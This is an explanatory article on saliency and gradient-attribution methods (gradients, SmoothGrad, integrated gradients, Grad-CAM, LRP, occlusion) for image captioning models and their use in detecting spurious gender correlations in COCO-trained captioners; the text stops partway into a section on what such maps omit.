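# Saliency and Gradient-Attribution Maps for Image Captioning Models: What They Show, What They Omit, and How They Are Used to Find Spurious Correlations

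## How captioning models produce words, and what it means to explain one

An image captioning model, or captioner, writes a description of a picture one word at a time. A saliency map for a captioner is a heatmap that scores each pixel or region of the picture by its effect on one word of the description. Researchers use these maps to check whether a word depends on the right part of the picture.

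In the standard example, a captioner receives a photograph of a woman on a snowboard and writes "a man riding a snowboard". The model may have chosen "man" because of the person, a small figure in winter clothing, or because of the snowboard, which captions in the training data mention more often with men than with women. *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) warns of models that write "man" for every snowboarding scene, and adds that even a correct "man" can be right for the wrong reasons. The model may also have relied little on the picture. *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions* (Ramanishka, Das and colleagues, 2016) asks whether a model that writes "woman" in a video caption recognised the woman, or whether "A woman" is just a likely way to begin a sentence.

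### From picture to word

Every captioner has an encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into words. In older designs, the encoder is a convolutional network, usually one first trained to classify photographs. Its later layers hold a coarse grid of features. In one captioner from *Explain and Improve* (Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020), the grid has 14 × 14 positions with 512 numbers at each. Each number measures how strongly some visual pattern occurs at that position.

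The decoder in these designs is a recurrent network, which carries a running state from one word to the next. With an attention module added, it works like this:

1. The network takes in the last word written and updates its state, which now summarises the prefix (the words already written).
2. The attention module compares the state with each grid position and gives the position a weight. The weights are positive and add up to one. The module then averages the grid features using these weights.
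3. A final layer combines the average with the state and gives every word in the vocabulary a score, the logit.
4. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.
5. The program picks a word, often the most probable one, adds it to the prefix and starts again, until it picks an end marker.

Some captioning models don't use attention. In the base model of Burns and colleagues, the image features only set the initial state of the recurrent network, so the image can affect the eighth word only through the seven steps before it.

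A logit can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax gives word $w$ with logit $z_w$ the probability

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, some 11,000 words in the COCO models of Sun and colleagues. Take a toy vocabulary of three words, with logits of 3 for "man", 2 for "woman" and 1 for "person". The probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now suppose that a change to the picture lifts "woman" to 3 and leaves the other logits alone. The probability of "man" falls to 0.47, although its own logit has not moved. Anyone who wants to explain "man" therefore has to choose a target score, the number to explain, and the choice matters. A region that speaks only for "woman" has no effect on the logit of "man" and a negative effect on its probability.

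Most captioners today are multimodal language models, which are large language models that also accept images. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. A visual encoder, typically a vision transformer, converts the picture into visual tokens, which are vectors in the same format that the language model uses for words. The visual tokens come first in the sequence, followed by the prompt ("Describe this image") and the caption so far. The sequence passes through many layers, each with many attention heads. Each token can draw only on tokens before it, so the internal states of the visual tokens stay the same as the caption grows. The state at the last position changes with each word, and it combines the information from the picture, the prompt and the caption so far that is used to predict the next word. One matrix multiplication turns that state into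 logits, and softmax converts them into probabilities as before.

A word is harder to explain in the newer design. The older captioner had one attention module at a known place between image and text, while a multimodal language model has attention in every head of every layer and mixes image and text throughout.

### One score per word, and a second source of evidence

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one answer from a fixed list, so there is one score to explain and the picture is the only evidence. A captioner repeats that exercise at every word. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes each step of text generation as a classification over the vocabulary whose input grows with every new word. The probability of a whole caption $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for image $I$ and prompt $q$ is the product of the steps:

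$$p(y \mid I, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the prefix at step $t$. A ten-word caption has ten target scores and needs ten maps. Not all of them are worth having. In "The young woman is wearing a floral dress", an example from Bousselham and colleagues, "woman", "floral" and "dress" refer to the picture, while "the" and "is" are there for the grammar.

The words a captioning model has already written, called the prefix, also influence its next word, sometimes more than the image does. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (Bhargava, 2019) shows three photographs for which a captioner wrote "a man in a suit and tie" although neither a suit nor a tie was visible. The training captions contain "a man in a" 2,658 times, and the next word is "suit" in 433 of those, or about one in six. Once the model has written "a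 man in a", that phrase makes "suit" more likely. A heatmap for "suit" would still have a brightest spot, because most methods rescale each map to run from zero to one. The reader would therefore see a highlighted region for a word that the model chose largely because of the preceding text.

It is hard to measure how much a given word in a caption depends on the image. In *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) reveal the image region by region, starting with the most important, and track the word's probability throughout. They consider it unreliable to simply blank out the whole image and check whether the probability drops, because the probability can rise and then fall again as regions are revealed. A word whose probability hardly changes depends more on learned language patterns than on the image.

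*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) points out that image evidence can affect a later word directly or through words already generated. Suppose a snowboard in the image makes the model more likely to generate "man", and "man" then makes "his" likely a few words later. A map for "his" normally holds the prefix fixed, including "man", so it can show little or no effect of the snowboard on "his" even when the snowboard is the reason for the pronoun.

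### Gradients, saliency maps and attention maps

Most saliency maps start from a gradient. The gradient of a target score has one number for each input value, which is the rate at which the score changes when that value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If a pixel has a gradient of 0.5 for the logit of "man", brightening it by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.005. If the gradient is negative, brightening the pixel lowers the logit. These estimates hold only for small changes. Grad-CAM and similar methods build a heatmap from gradients, while other methods cover parts of the image and measure how the score changes.

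An attention map looks similar but shows the weights from step 2 above, drawn over the picture. Each weight is a region's share of the average, not its effect on the score, so a region with a large weight may well lower the score for "man". Older captioners also fix the weights before scoring any word. "Man" and "woman" at the same position in the caption therefore share one attention map, which cannot explain why one word scored higher than the other. Sun and colleagues add that attention heatmaps cannot separate the image's contribution from that of the earlier words.

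### COCO and its gender labels

Much of the research on gender words in captions uses COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of everyday photographs from Flickr. For *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to write five captions for each picture, producing 413,915 captions for the 82,783 training images. They asked the workers to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, without proper names, and gave no instructions about gender.

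COCO marks people in its images but not men and women, so researchers mine the captions for labels. Burns and colleagues label an image "man" if at least one of its captions contains "man" and none contains "woman", do the reverse for "woman", and discard images whose captions mention both. *Balancing the Picture* (2023) applied a similar rule with longer word lists to the 118,287 training images of COCO's 2017 edition:

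| Label from captions | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 30,541 | 25.8% |
| Female | 11,781 | 9.9% |
| Undefined | 75,965 | 64.2% |

These labels come from what strangers wrote about a photograph, not from the people in it, and how accurate they appear depends on how they are checked. For *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (2020), three evaluators checked a sample of 400 images and confirmed 92% of the "women" labels and 95% of the "men" labels. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) had three workers judge the apparent gender of each person, with "unsure" as a permitted answer, and compared the results with caption-derived labels for 5,413 images. The two methods agreed on 66.3% of the images and contradicted each other on 1.4%. The remaining 32.3% could not reliably be given a single gender label, for instance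 because the person was too small or because the image showed people of different genders. Where both methods give a definite answer, they agree about 98% of the time, so the main problem is the images that should have had no label.

Caption writers often name a gender even when the image doesn't show it. Bhargava reproduces a COCO photograph of a distant snowboarder with an obscured face, whom two writers called "woman", one "man", one "guy" and one "snowboarder". The mining rule discards this image because its captions conflict. It keeps a blurred photograph of someone doing a wheelie on a motorcycle, where three writers put "man" and two put "person", although nothing in the image shows the rider's gender. The rule therefore keeps guesses when the writers follow the same stereotype.

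A captioning model learns to predict the words that caption writers use. If writers call a person whose gender is unclear a "man" because there is a motorcycle in the image, then the motorcycle is good evidence for the word "man", and training rewards the model for using it.

### When a correlation counts as spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it comes from chance or a third variable rather than a causal link. Machine learning researchers rarely use this definition. Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers for *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* and found a causal definition in 12. The other papers used one or more of four tests: whether the correlation holds on new data (126 papers), whether it is relevant to the task (104), whether using it does harm (80), and whether a human would use it (53).

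The tests can disagree about whether the link between snowboards and "man" is spurious. COCO's test images come from the same source as its training images and have a similar skew, so the link holds up rather well on them. It fails on a set with as many women as men on snowboards. It also fails the test of relevance, since a snowboard is not part of a person. Formal definitions do not remove the difficulty. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label, but such an attribute does predict the label within the training data, which is why models learn it.

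A workable definition of a spurious correlation in captioning is a link in the training data that predicts a word without being proper evidence for it. What counts as proper depends on what the captions are for. Bell and Wang argue that every definition requires a judgement of this kind, because spuriousness reflects the intentions of developers and users more than any property of the data.

A model may not rely on every spurious correlation in its training data. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, distinguishes all the attributes that correlate spuriously with a label from those a trained model relies on, which may be only some of them. Counting how often men and snowboards appear together in COCO's captions can help a reviewer identify a correlation to suspect, but tests on the captioner are needed to determine whether it used the snowboard to produce a particular word.

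### Location, reliance and acceptability

The reviewer who asks why the model wrote "man" is asking where the person is in the picture, what the model relied on when it wrote the word, and whether it was acceptable to rely on that.

A hand-drawn outline shows where an object is in a photograph, but finding out what the model relies on requires measuring how a word's score responds when the picture or the prefix changes. Evaluations often confuse the two because a map is easier to check against an outline than against the workings of a network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the difference in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*. They score their maps by overlap with object outlines and call the result plausibility, as opposed to faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model relies on. They avoid tests that alter the picture because, they argue,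 the model then writes a different text, which spoils the comparison. That objection has less force when the tester holds the prefix fixed and follows the score of one word.

Whether a captioner should rely on a particular cue depends on the application. Few people would mind if it used a nearby computer to recognise a mouse, which Burns and colleagues give as an example of helpful context, but people do object when it uses a kitchen to choose "woman". Cues on the person's own body can also be doubtful. Burns and colleagues note that their model can use clothing such as dresses to predict gender, which may not suit every application. A map that peaks on the dress would count as a hit when scored on location, but it would not show whether relying on the dress is acceptable.

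Researchers compute a saliency map to answer the question about reliance, but readers often treat it as an answer to all three questions. They then take a bright patch on the person as proof that the model detected her, used her appearance and was right to do so. If the patch falls on the snowboard, the model may still have represented the person well enough to produce a word for a human being and used the board only to choose between "man" and "woman", but the map can make it seem that the model missed her.

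## How a saliency map for one word is computed

To explain one word of a caption, a researcher runs the captioner forward once on the picture and the prefix, then picks one number from the output as the target score. Most methods then work backwards through the network from that number to the pixels. In occlusion, the researcher instead changes the picture and runs the network again. Let $S(x)$ be the target score for picture $x$, with the prefix and the network's weights held fixed.

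### Choosing the target score

The usual targets are the word's logit $z_w$ and its log-probability, $\log p_w$. Their gradients differ by one term:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_w}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial z_w}{\partial x} - \sum_v p_v \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial x}$$

The gradient of a word's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the average logit gradient of all the words in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the prefix is "a" and the model is nearly certain that the next word is "man" or "woman". If the outline of a person raises both logits equally, a logit map for "man" marks the outline, while a log-probability map leaves it almost blank and shows only what separates "man" from the alternatives.

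The probability itself is a third possible target. Its gradient is the log-probability's gradient multiplied by $p_w$, a single positive number, so methods that take one gradient at the original photograph give the same heatmap for both targets after rescaling. Methods that compare scores across several versions of the photograph can give different heatmaps.

Researchers start from different scores. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits, the scores before softmax. The paper gives the reason when it describes a related technique, which generates an image that maximises the score of one class. Maximising the probability instead can succeed by lowering the scores of the other classes. Sun and colleagues also start from the logit. Log-probability suits a captioner in one respect, because the model chooses a word by comparing it with others. A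 reviewer who asks what made the model write "man" at all may prefer the logit, but explaining why it chose "man" over "woman" calls for a target that includes both words.

The most direct such target is $z_{\text{man}} - z_{\text{woman}}$, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities because the softmax denominator cancels. A map for this target is a contrastive map. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) made a similar map for image classifiers by computing a map for each of two classes, rescaling both to run from zero to one, and subtracting one from the other. The rescaling discards the relative strength of the two maps, so the result is not quite a map of the difference in scores.

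A researcher can also compute one map for the whole caption. The caption's log-probability is the sum of its words' log-probabilities, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) used the caption's log-probability as the target for a captioner without attention. In one example, the map highlights a pizza and a man but not a nearby woman, whom the caption does not mention. A whole-caption map has a serious drawback for a reviewer looking for spurious correlations, because it does not show which word each region affected. If the caption contains both "man" and "snowboard", the snowboard is expected to be bright, and the reviewer cannot tell whether it also raised the probability of "man".

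### Reference captions and generated captions

The target word can be one that the model did not write. Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for individual words in human-written COCO captions, using the model's score for each word at its position in the caption. The usual way to get such a score is teacher forcing, which feeds the decoder the preceding words of the human caption instead of the model's own.

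Suppose the human caption is "a woman on a snowboard" and the model generates "a man riding a snowboard". At the second word, the prefix is "a" in both captions, so the network is in the same state. A map for "woman" then explains the score of a word the model did not output, and that score may have been very low. The last word, "snowboard", follows "a woman on a" in one caption and "a man riding a" in the other, so the decoder's state and the gradient differ. The same model can therefore give two different maps for the same word in the same photograph.

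Fixed captions make it easier to compare models, because the maps then explain the same words for every model. A map meant to show why a model wrote "man" in a particular caption must instead be computed from the caption that the model generated, as Sun and colleagues' maps are.

### The plain gradient

A captioner is a highly non-linear function of its input, but for small changes around a given photograph $x_0$ a straight-line function approximates it:

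$$S(x) \approx S(x_0) + g \cdot (x - x_0), \qquad g = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

Replacing the network by this function is called linearisation. The vector $g$ is the gradient, and the simplest saliency map displays it as an image. To compute $g$, a program starts with a gradient of 1 at the logit for "man" and 0 at every other logit, then applies the chain rule layer by layer back to the pixels. This procedure is backpropagation, which is also used in training, but here the weights stay fixed. In a recurrent captioner, the image may affect the target word through several earlier steps, and backpropagation adds up all these effects.

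A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and a single backward pass gives a gradient for each. To get one number per pixel, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest magnitude among the three colour channels:

$$M_{ij} = \max_c |g_{ijc}|$$

Taking magnitudes discards the sign of each gradient, which shows only whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, though both are evidence for "ball". They found that magnitudes gave clearer maps for ordinary photographs, while signs were informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

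The same backward pass also computes gradients for the words in the prefix. A captioner represents each of these words as an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers, and Sun and colleagues add up the gradients within each vector to get one score per word. Gradient methods can thus show how sensitive the prediction of "snowboard" is to the earlier word "riding" as well as to the picture.

### SmoothGrad

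Plain gradient maps are grainy, with bright pixels scattered across the picture. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that the gradient fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. They took an image and a second one that looked identical to a human, and followed the gradient of a single pixel along the line between them. It changed substantially, although the classifier gave the correct label at every point. SmoothGrad averages out such fluctuations by computing the gradient for $n$ noisy copies of the picture:

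$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} g(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The noise $\varepsilon_k$ is sampled separately for each copy. A standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Each copy requires one forward and one backward pass, and a captioner uses the same prefix for every copy.

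Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye because no correct map exists for comparison, and they acknowledge that the scattered pixels may matter to the network. Their experiments show that averaging makes the maps cleaner, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

The colour scale also affects how clean a map looks. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the others, and scaling the colours to those pixels can make the rest of the map almost black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile.

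### Gradient times input

A gradient measures how the score would respond to a small change, which is different from how much a pixel contributes to the score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments, whose value after ten years is

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar does more in the second investment. But if someone has put 1,000 dollars into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 dollars to the total and the second only 100. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions:

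$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear function without a constant term, the contributions add up exactly to the score. For a network, $a_i$ estimates how much the score would fall if input $i$ were set to zero. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) classifies the method as a first-order approximation around a baseline of zero. The method needs one backward pass, works at pixel resolution and keeps the signs, which now show whether each input contributes positively or negatively to the score.

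Because the gradient is multiplied by the input, an input of zero always gets a contribution of zero. If the network encodes black as zero, a snowboarder's black jacket cannot appear on the map, however much the model relies on it. Some networks first subtract the average training image from each picture, so pixels of the average colour disappear from the map instead. The multiplication also copies edges from the photograph into the map. Smilkov and colleagues point out that this can make a map look sharp even where the gradient has no edges.

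### Integrated gradients

Gradient times input uses the gradient at the photograph alone. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline picture $x'$ to the photograph:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

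The baseline should contain no evidence, so for photographs it is usually a black image. A program makes a series of pictures that brighten gradually from black to the full photograph. It computes the gradient of the target score at each picture, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. Averaging captures effects that have levelled off at full brightness, which the gradient at the photograph alone does not show.

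The contributions add up to the difference between the two scores:

$$\sum_i a_i = S(x) - S(x')$$

This property, called completeness, can be used to check the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the right value, and they recommend adding steps if the error is larger. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a recurrent translation system, and a recurrent captioner may need a similar number.

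Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the map accounts for nearly the whole score. A black image usually meets this condition for a classifier, but it may not for a captioner, because the prefix alone can make a word likely. Suppose "man" has a probability of 0.6 after "a" with the photograph and 0.2 with a black image. The contributions in the map add up to the difference, 0.4, and the map omits the remaining 0.2.

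The method gives each pixel a signed score. With a black baseline, black pixels get a score of zero because they do not change along the path. Gradient times input has the same weakness.

### Guided backpropagation

Convolutional networks typically apply a function called ReLU after each layer, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Ordinary backpropagation passes a signal back through a ReLU only if its input was positive on the way forward. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a second condition, that the signal coming back must be positive too. If $f$ is the input to the ReLU and $R$ the signal arriving from above, the ReLU passes down

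$$R' = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } f > 0 \text{ and } R > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Guided backpropagation removes the signals of units that lower the target score. It takes one backward pass and produces a crisp, pixel-resolution picture of edges and textures. Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is no longer a true gradient. Pixel values can still be negative, because the first layer of filters lies below the first ReLU, but a negative value no longer means that the pixel is evidence against the word.

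Guided backpropagation maps also depend little on the target. In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, the maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph are nearly identical. A captioner's maps for "man" and "snowboard" could be just as similar, which would make them useless for deciding which object supported which word.

### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. The features there correspond to larger visual patterns than pixels do, such as parts of objects, and they still have positions. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of a grid with $Z$ cells. The calculation has three steps:

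1. Compute the gradient of the target score with respect to every $A^k_{ij}$ and average it over the grid, which gives one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

2. In each cell, multiply every channel by its weight, add up the results and set negative sums to zero:

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij} \Big)$$

3. Enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the photograph and rescale the values for display.

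In a small example, a 2 × 2 grid has three channels, which respond to the shape of a person, to long hair and to a board. A woman with long hair is in the top-left cell and a snowboard is in the bottom-left cell. The score for "man" is a weighted sum of each channel's total over the grid, with weights 1, −3 and 2. The gradient of the score with respect to each channel is therefore the same in every cell, so averaging it over the grid gives these three weights.

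| Cell | Person shape | Long hair | Board | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sums add up to 4, the score for "man". The ReLU turns the −2 into 0. After rescaling, the bottom-left cell has the value 1 and all the others 0, so the displayed map shows only the board.

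In a real captioner the layers above the grid are not linear, so the weights come from a linear approximation of them. Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU to keep only the features that raise the score, and they argue that negative areas probably belong to other categories. Without the ReLU, their maps sometimes marked more than the target object and were worse at locating it. They also describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients before step 1 to show regions whose removal would raise the score.

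Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Its main limitation is low resolution. Each cell of a 14 × 14 grid over a photograph 224 pixels wide covers 16 × 16 pixels, and smoothly enlarging the map hides the cell boundaries without adding detail. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from progressively earlier layers get worse, because the features there respond to smaller and less meaningful patterns.

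The method needs little change for captioners with attention. Sun and colleagues backpropagate from the target word through the decoder and its attention module to the image features, then proceed as above. Some of their models use 36 regions from an object detector instead of a grid, and Grad-CAM scores each region.

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. The product gets its dependence on the target word from Grad-CAM and its fine detail from guided backpropagation. A pixel that is zero in either map is zero in the product, so any region that Grad-CAM's ReLU has removed does not appear in the final map.

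### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the target score among the inputs. LRP starts with the score as the "relevance" of the output. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it, until all of it has reached the inputs. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes the underlying principle as conservation, meaning that the relevances in every layer add up to the score. Positive relevance marks evidence for the word, and negative relevance evidence against it.

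The map depends on the rule for dividing relevance. Let unit $j$ have relevance $R_j$ and receive $z_{ij} = y_i w_{ij}$ from unit $i$, where $y_i$ is the value of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight of the connection. Its total input is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$, where $b_j$ is a constant called the bias. The ε-rule divides the relevance in proportion to what each unit sent:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \, \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}$$

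The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The α-rule handles positive and negative inputs separately:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left( (1+\alpha) \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} - \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-} \right)$$

Here $z_{ij}^+$ is $z_{ij}$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, $z_{ij}^-$ is the negative part, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are their sums over $i$. Suppose a unit with relevance 2 receives 5 from one unit and −3 from another, with no bias. The ε-rule with a tiny $\varepsilon$ assigns them 5 and −3. The α-rule assigns them 4 and −2 if α is 1, and 2 and 0 if α is 0. Each pair adds up to 2, but the α-rule with α = 0 assigns no negative relevance.

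Sun and colleagues use the α-rule with α = 0 in the convolutional layers of the encoder and the ε-rule with $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 in the decoder. With α = 0, a feature passes its relevance only to the inputs that excited it, and the relevance keeps its sign. So if the decoder gives a "long hair" feature negative relevance for "man", the pixels that excited that feature also receive negative relevance.

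For their captioner with two recurrent networks, Sun and colleagues propagate relevance as follows:

1. Start from the logit of the target word and divide it between the attention module's output and the state of the second recurrent network.
2. Pass the relevance of that state back through the second recurrent network.
3. At the attention module, divide the relevance between the image features and a vector that carries information from the text.
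4. Pass the rest back through the first recurrent network to the previous word, to an average of the image features and to the states of the step before.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each earlier word, back to the start of the caption.
6. Add up the relevance that the image features have collected over all the steps and pass it through the encoder to the pixels.

The last step averages each pixel's relevance over the colour channels and sums each earlier word's relevance over its embedding dimensions. One backward pass therefore gives signed scores for both the image and the earlier words.

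Step 3 requires a decision because the image features affect the attention module's output in two ways. The module averages them, and they also help set the weights of that average. Sun and colleagues treat the weights as constants and pass no relevance through them. If a feature has the value 2 at a position with weight 0.5, and 4 at a position with weight 0.25, each position contributes 1 to the average and receives the same relevance. The justification is that attention mainly serves to weight features. The drawback is that the map omits a region's effect on the weights. If the snowboard caused the module to shift weight from the person's face to their clothing, the map would not show that effect, whereas a gradient would include it.

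Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP with the ε-rule gives the same result as gradient times input if every non-linear function in the network is a ReLU. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had reached the same conclusion for piecewise-linear networks, provided that the calculation includes the biases and $\varepsilon$ is vanishingly small. The equivalence does not extend to a whole captioner, because recurrent decoders contain gates that multiply signals together, which the proof by Ancona and colleagues excludes, and because the α-rule uses different arithmetic.

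Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input but receive different LRP maps. They consider this a defect, since an explanation should not depend on how a network arranges its calculation. Their objection does not apply to the ε-rule where it coincides with gradient times input, because a gradient depends only on the function the network computes, but the α-rule has no such guarantee.

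### Occlusion

Occlusion measures the effect of a region by covering it. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In one example, covering the face of a Pomeranian made that label much less likely, and the classifier's answer changed to "tennis ball", after the ball that was also in the picture. For a captioner, the researcher keeps the prefix fixed and records the score of one word:

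$$a_P = S(x) - S(x_{\setminus P})$$

where $x_{\setminus P}$ is the picture with patch $P$ covered. A positive value means that the patch supported the word. A negative value means that the score rose when the patch disappeared.

Occlusion doesn't use gradients, so it works on a captioner whose weights are secret, as long as the provider reports the probability of a chosen word after a chosen prefix. However, it requires many runs. Covering a 224 × 224 pixel photograph with non-overlapping 8 × 8 patches, one at a time, takes 784 runs. If the caption is fixed, each run gives new scores for all its words, so the same 784 runs yield a map for every word. Gradient methods need a separate backward pass for each word.

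The map depends heavily on the size of the patch. Ancona and colleagues show maps of the same picture made with squares of different sizes, and only the larger squares bring out the main subject. A small square may hide too little of an object to affect the score, since the model can recognise the object from the rest, while a large one may cover both the person and the board.

Ancona and colleagues also connect occlusion with the gradient methods. Setting a single input to zero changes the score by the input's value times its average gradient as that input alone grows from zero to its full value. Integrated gradients with a black baseline takes a similar average, but as all the inputs grow together.

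| Method | Resolution | Cost for one word | Needs the weights | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Pixel | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Yes | Usually dropped; they refer to brightness |
| SmoothGrad | Pixel | About 50 of each | Yes | As for the plain gradient |
| Gradient times input | Pixel | 1 of each | Yes | Kept |
| Integrated gradients | Pixel | 20–300 of each, sometimes 1,000 | Yes | Kept |
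| Guided backpropagation | Pixel | 1 of each | Yes | Negative signals removed at every ReLU |
| Grad-CAM | Grid cell | 1 forward and part of a backward pass | Yes | Negative sums set to zero |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Pixel | 1 forward pass, 1 full and 1 partial backward pass | Yes | Regions with negative sums removed |
| LRP | Pixel | 1 of each | Yes | Kept, apart from inhibition within layers that use α = 0 |
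| Occlusion | Patch | 1 forward pass per patch | No | Kept |

### Visual tokens in a transformer

Gradient methods work on any model whose target score is a differentiable function of the input, including transformers. In *Explaining transformer-based image captioning models*, Cornia, Baraldi and Cucchiara (2022) applied the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients to three transformer captioners and made one map for each generated word. One of their encoders is a vision transformer that divides the picture into 49 patches of 32 × 32 pixels and turns each into a vector of 768 numbers. The other is an object detector that turns each detected region into a vector.

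In a multimodal language model the backward pass starts at the logit or log-probability of the target word, at the last position in the sequence. It runs through all the layers and attention heads to the visual tokens, and also to the tokens of the prompt and the caption so far. Each visual token $v_k$ then has a gradient with as many numbers as the token itself, often thousands. To draw a map, a researcher has to reduce these to one number. The length of the gradient vector gives an unsigned measure of sensitivity. Gradient times input gives a signed contribution:

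$$r_k = \sum_d v_{kd} \, \frac{\partial S}{\partial v_{kd}}$$

where $d$ runs over the numbers in the token. Grad-CAM treats each $d$ as a channel and the $n$ visual tokens as the cells of the grid:

$$r_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_d v_{kd} \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S}{\partial v_{jd}} \Big)$$

Finally, the program arranges the values in patch order, so that 49 tokens give a 7 × 7 grid, and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph.

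The two formulas can disagree because Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all the tokens. For example, two tokens might both have the value 1 in some dimension, with a gradient of 1 for the token on the snowboard and −1 for the token on the person. Gradient times input gives contributions of 1 and −1. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to a weight of zero, so that dimension contributes nothing for either token, even before the ReLU is applied. The averaging made no difference in the 2 × 2 example because each channel had the same gradient in every cell.

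A visual token also corresponds only loosely to its patch. In each layer of the vision transformer, patches exchange information through attention, so the token for a patch of snow may carry information about the snowboarder beside it by the time it reaches the language model. A bright cell in a token map shows that the token affected the word, but the evidence may have come from elsewhere in the picture.

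Continuing the backward pass through the encoder to the pixels avoids this problem, but the pixel gradients are likely to be noisy. For the vision transformer, Cornia and colleagues compute pixel scores and then combine them within regions that a separate object detector has found. For the detector-based captioners, their maps stop at the detected regions, which have the same weakness as visual tokens if the detector's features draw on the area around each box.

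## What the calculation leaves out

A saliency map loses information by summarizing a captioning model's response to an image as one number per pixel or region. Some of this loss comes from the formula used, such as Grad-CAM's removal of negative values, and can be avoided with a different formula. The rest occurs with any method that uses gradients, or with any map that gives each region a single number.

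### Negative influence

In the 2 × 2 example of the previous section, the cell with the long-haired woman lowers the score for "man" by 2, and the cell with the snowboard raises it by 6. Grad-CAM turns the −2 into 0, so the woman gets the same value as the two empty cells. A reviewer would naturally conclude that she had no effect on the score, although covering her would raise it from 4 to 6.

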